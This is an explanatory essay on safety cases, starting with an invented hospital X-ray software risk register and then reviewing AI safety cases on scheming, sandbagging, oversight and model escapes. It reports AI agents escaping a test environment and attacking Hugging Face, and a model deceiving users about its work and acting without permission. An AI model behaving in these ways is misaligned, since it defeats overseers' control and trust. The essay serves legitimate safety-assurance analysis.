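In an invented example, a hospital uses software to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. During the day, the software moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, and a radiologist reads every X-ray within an hour. The hospital wants to renew the software's approval for another year and extend it to nights. At present, the duty radiologist reads every X-ray taken at night, and patients can wait two hours. Under the new plan, the radiologist would read flagged X-rays within ten minutes and leave the rest until morning.

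If the software misses a collapsed lung, the X-ray could therefore go unread for most of the night. The hospital takes about 6,000 chest X-rays at night each year, and about 60 of them show a collapsed lung.

The hospital uses three grades. A weakness is "serious" if it could contribute to a death or lasting injury and nobody has shown that this is rare enough to accept. It is "moderate" if it could delay treatment without lasting harm, or if worse harm is possible but the hospital has evidence that it is rare. It is "minor" if it has no effect on patients. The medical director, who had no part in writing the safety case, receives this register on 1 February. Its grades apply to night use.

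| Weakness | Category | Severity without and with safeguards | Owner | Proposed disposition | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The safety case makes no claim about children under 16 | Declared limitation | Serious; minor with an age check | Radiology IT manager | Restrict use: the age check sends every child's X-ray straight to the duty radiologist | 1 February next year, or any change to the patient records system |
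| 2. Nobody has tested the software on X-rays from portable machines | Evidence gap | Serious; no safeguard | Supplier's head of testing | Gather evidence: run the software on 100 stored portable X-rays that show a collapsed lung | 30 April |
| 3. Two panels of radiologists disagree about how many small collapsed lungs the software missed in tests | Unresolved uncertainty | Serious; moderate with nurses' checks every two hours | Clinical director | Accept | 1 September |
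| 4. In November the hospital switched on image sharpening on its main X-ray machine | Drift | Serious; no safeguard | Radiology manager | Fix: send the software unsharpened copies, as before | 1 March, when night use would start |
| 5. Nobody has checked the monthly report that compares the software's flags with radiologists' findings | Evidence gap | Minor | Supplier's support manager | Gather evidence: check one report by hand | 31 October |

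Entries 2 and 4 are serious and have no safeguard, so the director can't approve night use as the hospital requested it. The two entries need different treatment because they fall into different categories.

Entry 4 is more urgent because the software has been reading sharpened X-rays, which are outside its baseline, since November. The daytime risk is only moderate, since a radiologist reads everything within an hour, but the correction takes an afternoon, so there is no reason to wait until March. The director suspends the software until the radiology manager has made the change and a technician has confirmed that the copies match the old format. The director also asks a radiologist to check whether the software missed any of the collapsed lungs found since November.

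Entry 2 cannot be closed in an afternoon. But the hospital takes only about four portable X-rays a night, so the duty radiologist can read all of them. If IT sends them straight to the radiologist and tests that this works, the weakness no longer affects night use of the software on the main machine. The supplier still has to run its test by 30 April, and the restriction stays if it misses that date.

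Entry 1 is acceptable because the age check works. The IT manager tried it with dummy records and found that it treats a patient with no date of birth as a child, which is the safe choice.

Entry 3 is a closer decision. One panel counted nine misses among 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung, and the other counted four. All the missed collapses were small. At the higher count, the software would miss about 3%, or one or two of the roughly 45 patients a year whose collapsed lungs would show up on the main machine at night. Nurses check these patients' breathing every two hours and call a doctor if it gets worse. The clinical director is willing to accept this uncertainty until 1 September, when the software will have been in night use for six months.

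That review will rely on the monthly report in entry 5. If the report is wrong, the hospital could count no misses and conclude that the software is doing well. The weakness in entry 5 looked minor on its own, but it affects whether the hospital can safely accept another weakness, so the director brings the deadline for entry 5 forward to 30 June.

The restrictions also need to be considered together. Children account for about one X-ray a night, which brings the total that bypass the software and go to the duty radiologist to about five, a manageable number. If the hospital had also sent the sharpened images to the radiologist, all 16 X-rays a night would have bypassed the software and night approval would have been pointless.

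The director's decision has four parts.

- Daytime use can continue until 1 February next year, once the software is receiving unsharpened copies.
- Night use can start on 1 March for adults' X-rays from the main machine, if the age check and the rerouting of portable X-rays both pass a final test.
- Night use of the software on portable X-rays is refused until the supplier has tested it and the hospital has revised the safety case.
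- Approval for night use lapses on 1 September unless the clinical director has completed the review with a report that somebody has checked.

### What one changed label does

Now suppose the supplier had entered the second weakness as an unresolved uncertainty, writing "Performance on portable X-rays is uncertain but probably similar to the main machine." About 15 of the 60 collapsed lungs a year would be imaged on portable X-rays. At a miss rate of 3%, the software would miss 0.45 of these a year, or roughly one every two years. The supplier adds that nurses check these patients too, and grades the weakness as moderate.

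The register now has only one serious entry, which the radiology manager can correct in an afternoon. The clinical director accepts the doubts about portable X-rays and small collapsed lungs. Night use starts on 1 March for all adults. The supplier's head of testing is no longer the owner, and nobody has to run the test on the 100 stored X-rays.

The software is unchanged, but the estimated 3% miss rate comes from a different machine. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, and these often produce poorer images. If the true miss rate on these X-rays is 20%, the software will miss about three collapsed lungs a year instead of one every two years. The nurses' checks may also work less well, because many of these patients already have trouble breathing, which makes a change harder to notice.

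The review on 1 September might not reveal the problem. In six months the hospital would expect only seven or eight collapsed lungs on portable X-rays taken at night. If the software missed 20% of them, there would still be about a one in five chance that it caught all of the first seven. The test on stored X-rays would probably have shown about 20 misses, without putting any patient at risk.

The director can prevent this by accepting an estimate of likelihood only if it rests on evidence about the situation in doubt. Results from the main machine count as evidence about portable X-rays only if somebody has shown that the two are comparable. Otherwise the effect is unknown and the grade goes back to serious, as it would for the autopilot's missing tenth test. The wrong category would still leave the hospital with nobody responsible for the test, so someone other than the supplier should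 check the category of every serious or moderate entry.

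## What reviews of frontier AI safety cases show

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

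The team used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to devise, and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Looking for reasons against deployment offsets the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for supporting evidence. The team also judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as exploratory research. DeepMind could have made this clear by stating the document's purpose in one sentence.

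### DeepMind's argument

The safety case is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A system with such goals is "misaligned". The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it were misaligned. Two lower claims support this claim.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge.
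2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

For the first claim, DeepMind cited published research and its own threat modelling (analysis of how harm could occur). For the second, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The reviewers praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release those tests for others to use. An argument from inability also avoids the harder task of proving that a model has the right goals. DeepMind was open about weaknesses too, and had already named 10 of the 20 defeaters the reviewers listed. The reviewers regarded the shortcomings as typical of the field and allowed that DeepMind may have unpublished supporting documents.

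Showing that the model lacks one of the two abilities is enough only if severe harm requires both. The reviewers doubt that severe harm requires both, because the software and people around a model can supply some of what the model lacks. They recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities. This would strengthen the argument but would not cover harms that require neither, such as an honest mistake with serious consequences.

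### Faults in the claim itself

Some findings are faults that need repair and belong in none of the four categories. The most basic is that DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm that significantly affects humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

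The missing definition affects the argument about stealth. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers respond with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

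But Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. DeepMind could also answer that a computer outage, however expensive, does not significantly harm humanity. Neither side can show the other is wrong until somebody defines the term, and more tests of Gemini would not help.

DeepMind also does not describe the system that the safety case covers. It could be the model alone, or the model with tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean one laboratory or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers therefore wrote their own description of a deployed system, listing eleven components. In their view, DeepMind's tests cover only one of these, the language model. Without a description from DeepMind, nobody has a baseline for showing later that the system has drifted.

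The top claim is also broader than the argument for it. The claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but DeepMind's argument is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers understand that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it expects oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemes. They recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

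A signal cabinet's minimum temperature is a declared limitation that operators can meet with a heater. Narrowing the claim to scheming would not create a similar limitation, because nothing can restrict a model to one way of causing harm. If this safety case leaves out mistakes and misuse, DeepMind needs other safety cases to cover them.

### Gaps in the evidence

DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the claim about workplace oversight. The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. This is an evidence gap, and closing it requires either access to confidential threat modelling or, if none exists, doing the threat modelling. The reviewers ask developers to state when they are withholding evidence and what part it plays in the argument.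 This would show which remedy applies.

Other sources exist but support a weaker claim than DeepMind's. DeepMind cites "expert consensus" that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. According to the reviewers, one of the two main sources supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but does not specify the level required. The other also covers failures that require no situational awareness. Further sources measure situational awareness without showing the level at which it becomes dangerous.

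For now, this weakness is a gap, because DeepMind could still define "basic", survey experts to check whether they agree, and run harmless simulations that vary how much a model knows about its surroundings. If doubt remains after these steps, DeepMind could call it an unresolved uncertainty. Direct evidence may never exist, because nobody can run an experiment in which models with different degrees of awareness try to cause a disaster.

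Nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They also think that only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. A model might fail the other three because it plans badly, for example.

The reviewers judged how strongly the results support each claim by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini performs poorly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. They did not publish numerical scores because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlap. The two people who did this work found the process valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.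 This fits the view that numbers are more useful for examining an argument than for deciding on it.

DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have deliberately underperformed ("sandbagged") but took no measures against it. The reviewers complain that there is no proof the model didn't sandbag. Proof may be too high a standard, but DeepMind could have used techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities. Until it does, there is an evidence gap about whether the model sandbagged.

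### Four months without a trigger

DeepMind's safety case covers Gemini's "immediate successors" within four months, but this limit is informal and DeepMind did not tie it to anything measurable. The reviewers want developers to state what would trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a change in how people use the model.

Gemini's model card, a public summary of the model and its tests, relies on alert thresholds. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. This margin is sensible, but it works only if abilities grow slowly enough between tests.

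These capabilities may not stay at their current level, because developers are trying to increase them. Planning, awareness of the setting and an understanding of what other people think make an assistant more useful, but they also make scheming easier. Railway suppliers, by contrast, do not deliberately make their equipment cabinets colder after approval. DeepMind could handle these planned changes as medical device makers do, by stating in advance which tests each successor must pass before anyone uses it.

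### Whether the remaining doubts are acceptable

According to the reviewers, DeepMind considers its own defeaters important but expects the safety case to hold for the near future. The reviewers reply that nobody can accept the residual risk while a safety case has unmitigated defeaters.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been incapable of causing severe harm, as DeepMind expected, even though its safety case did not establish this.

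Taken literally, the reviewers' rule is too strict, because Assurance 2.0 allows a doubt to remain once somebody has assessed its risk and accepted it. In their recommendations to developers, the reviewers ask for an estimate of the risk from each remaining defeater and a reason for accepting it. This is a better rule because DeepMind's ten defeaters differ a good deal. One is that DeepMind compared the model with very few people, so the human scores are unreliable. DeepMind could test more people or estimate how far the comparison might shift. Another is that AI systems may get weaker oversight than employees, especially if people have to check large amounts of AI-written code. The claim about stealth depends on that oversight, so DeepMind should not accept the doubt without evidence of how well the oversight works.

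DeepMind gave no estimate and no reason for any of the ten. A forecast about the near future is also not enough to answer all of them. For example, one is that a model might act faster than the people overseeing it, and AI systems already do many tasks faster than people.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports with access to unpublished material.

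Anthropic's first report, in 2025, was practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would, through their own actions, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible", and agrees. Anthropic also specified which future models the conclusion would cover, so readers could check whether it applied to a new model.

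"Very low but not negligible" describes the total risk and does not distinguish evidence gaps from unresolved uncertainties. Readers who want to know whether more work would help have to look for the separate weaknesses underlying that judgment.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May 2026, in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the claim is therefore unsupported rather than false.

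METR published separate reviews of the report Anthropic first sent and of the changes Anthropic planned to make. It promised another review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore tell what each opinion covers, and a company cannot fairly quote METR's opinion of one draft as approval of another.

METR also told readers how much it had to leave out of a wider study. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report gives the dates of the assessment (16 February to 16 March) and states that, except where noted, none of the companies had further redacted information that was important to the conclusions. Members of the public therefore know what they still have to take METR's word for.

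Outside review of Anthropic's reports is not automatic. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the report of August 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so. Anthropic's report covers events up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz considers a long delay at the current pace of AI development. Stating the date is still useful because readers then know from when to look for drift. But without an external review, there is no independent check on whether Anthropic has described its weaknesses correctly, and METR's verdict in May shows that such a check can change the assessment.

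### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most safety cases for AI concern a finished model. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, which it describes as an "aspirational north star".

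A safety case for a training run covers a system that does not exist yet. Tests of the current model may provide little evidence about the model that emerges a month later, so the argument has to rest mainly on how the model is contained and what would make the company stop training. OpenAI takes this approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's goals. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

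One of OpenAI's restrictions meets several of the checks for a declared limitation. The company believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has cut the whole training cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, so it would learn of some failures before they mattered. OpenAI introduced these controls after an incident in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It no longer considers isolation sufficient by itself. OpenAI is less clear about who decides, writing that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions without specifying which ones it must review.

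Safety cases for AI are less rigorous than those for aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI attributes to the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability. This treats the shortfall as unresolved uncertainty, and some of it surely is. But if a developer had no record of which computers a training run could reach, for example, that would be an evidence gap, and complexity would not justify leaving it open. A reviewer should ask OpenAI to list its shortfalls one by one, so that the general difficulty does not hide work that somebody could do now.

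When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it treated poor test results as evidence against release rather than as mere uncertainty. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could have argued that laboratory tests might not predict behaviour in ordinary use, but it was right to count the failed tests as evidence against release.

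### A measurement that stops at 16 hours

METR also measures AI models' 50% time horizons, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

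Suppose a developer claims that such a model could not complete a 40-hour research project even half the time. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" does not support this claim because it is only a lower limit, and the true figure could be 20 hours or 200. A safety case that relies on a model's inability needs an upper limit.

The weakness is an evidence gap, because somebody could create longer tasks. This would be expensive, but a large AI company can afford it. If three people each completed 30 tasks of 40 hours to show how long the tasks take, they would need 3,600 hours in total, or about two years' work for one person.

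The developer might object that model capabilities keep growing. If time horizons doubled every four months, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would have a successor at 64 hours eight months later, perhaps before the new tasks were ready. The gap would then reopen with every model, and "uncertainty" might seem the more accurate label.

But the developer would have no inconclusive results, and the milder label would let it accept the risk without paying for the tasks. If measurement can't keep up, the developer should drop the claim and limit what the model can access, so that safety no longer depends on how long a task the model can complete.

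The category also depends on who is making the claim, as the table shows.

| Claim | What the 16-hour limit means |
|---|---|
| METR: "Our tasks measure horizons reliably up to 16 hours" | Declared limitation, since METR claims no reliable measurement above that |
| Developer: "The model's horizon is below 40 hours" | Evidence gap until somebody runs longer tasks |
| The same claim, after longer tasks have given conflicting results | Unresolved uncertainty |
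| The same claim, approved for an older model with a horizon of 5 hours | Drift, if the developer has since switched to the newer model |

### The criticism from safety engineers

DeepMind's reviewers and METR examined particular documents, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the whole approach to safety cases in frontier AI. AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification holds only if the methods behind the record carry over to frontier AI, and Feakins and colleagues find that too few have.

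Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of AI safety cases. Safety engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system's retirement, whereas AI researchers mostly write theirs once a model exists, to show that tests found no dangerous abilities. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found the same fault.

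The reviewers reach a similar conclusion about timing, arguing that test results cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without evidence about how the company builds its models, controls changes and runs its organisation. This support is useful but not entirely independent, because both groups draw on the same engineering tradition.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some AI researchers already discuss steps throughout a system's life, and that one framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. They also expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and OpenAI makes a similar point about complexity. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have a bad effect on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case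 does collect evidence throughout development. OpenAI's proposals for training and its review at each stage move in the direction Feakins and colleagues want, though the company may not have been responding to their criticism.

Their own proposals are strongest on routine work, in which developers identify hazards, log them, reduce the risk from each and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Their two example hazards are help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its own goals behind good behaviour. The argument for each draws on measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. DeepMind could have used such a log to show which harms its safety case covered and which it left to others.

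They are less convincing on the worst outcomes. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem. But if the benefit of reducing a risk is infinite, no amount of effort or expense is disproportionate, and the developer could never stop reducing it. Before applying the principle, somebody would have to set a finite value on the harm or decide what chance of it society will tolerate.

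Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reported that a new training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the remaining scheming may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. The percentage alone is not enough reason to accept that risk. At a rate of 1%, a model with 10,000 opportunities to scheme in a year could still scheme up to 100 times, and whoever accepts the risk needs to know what the model could do each time.
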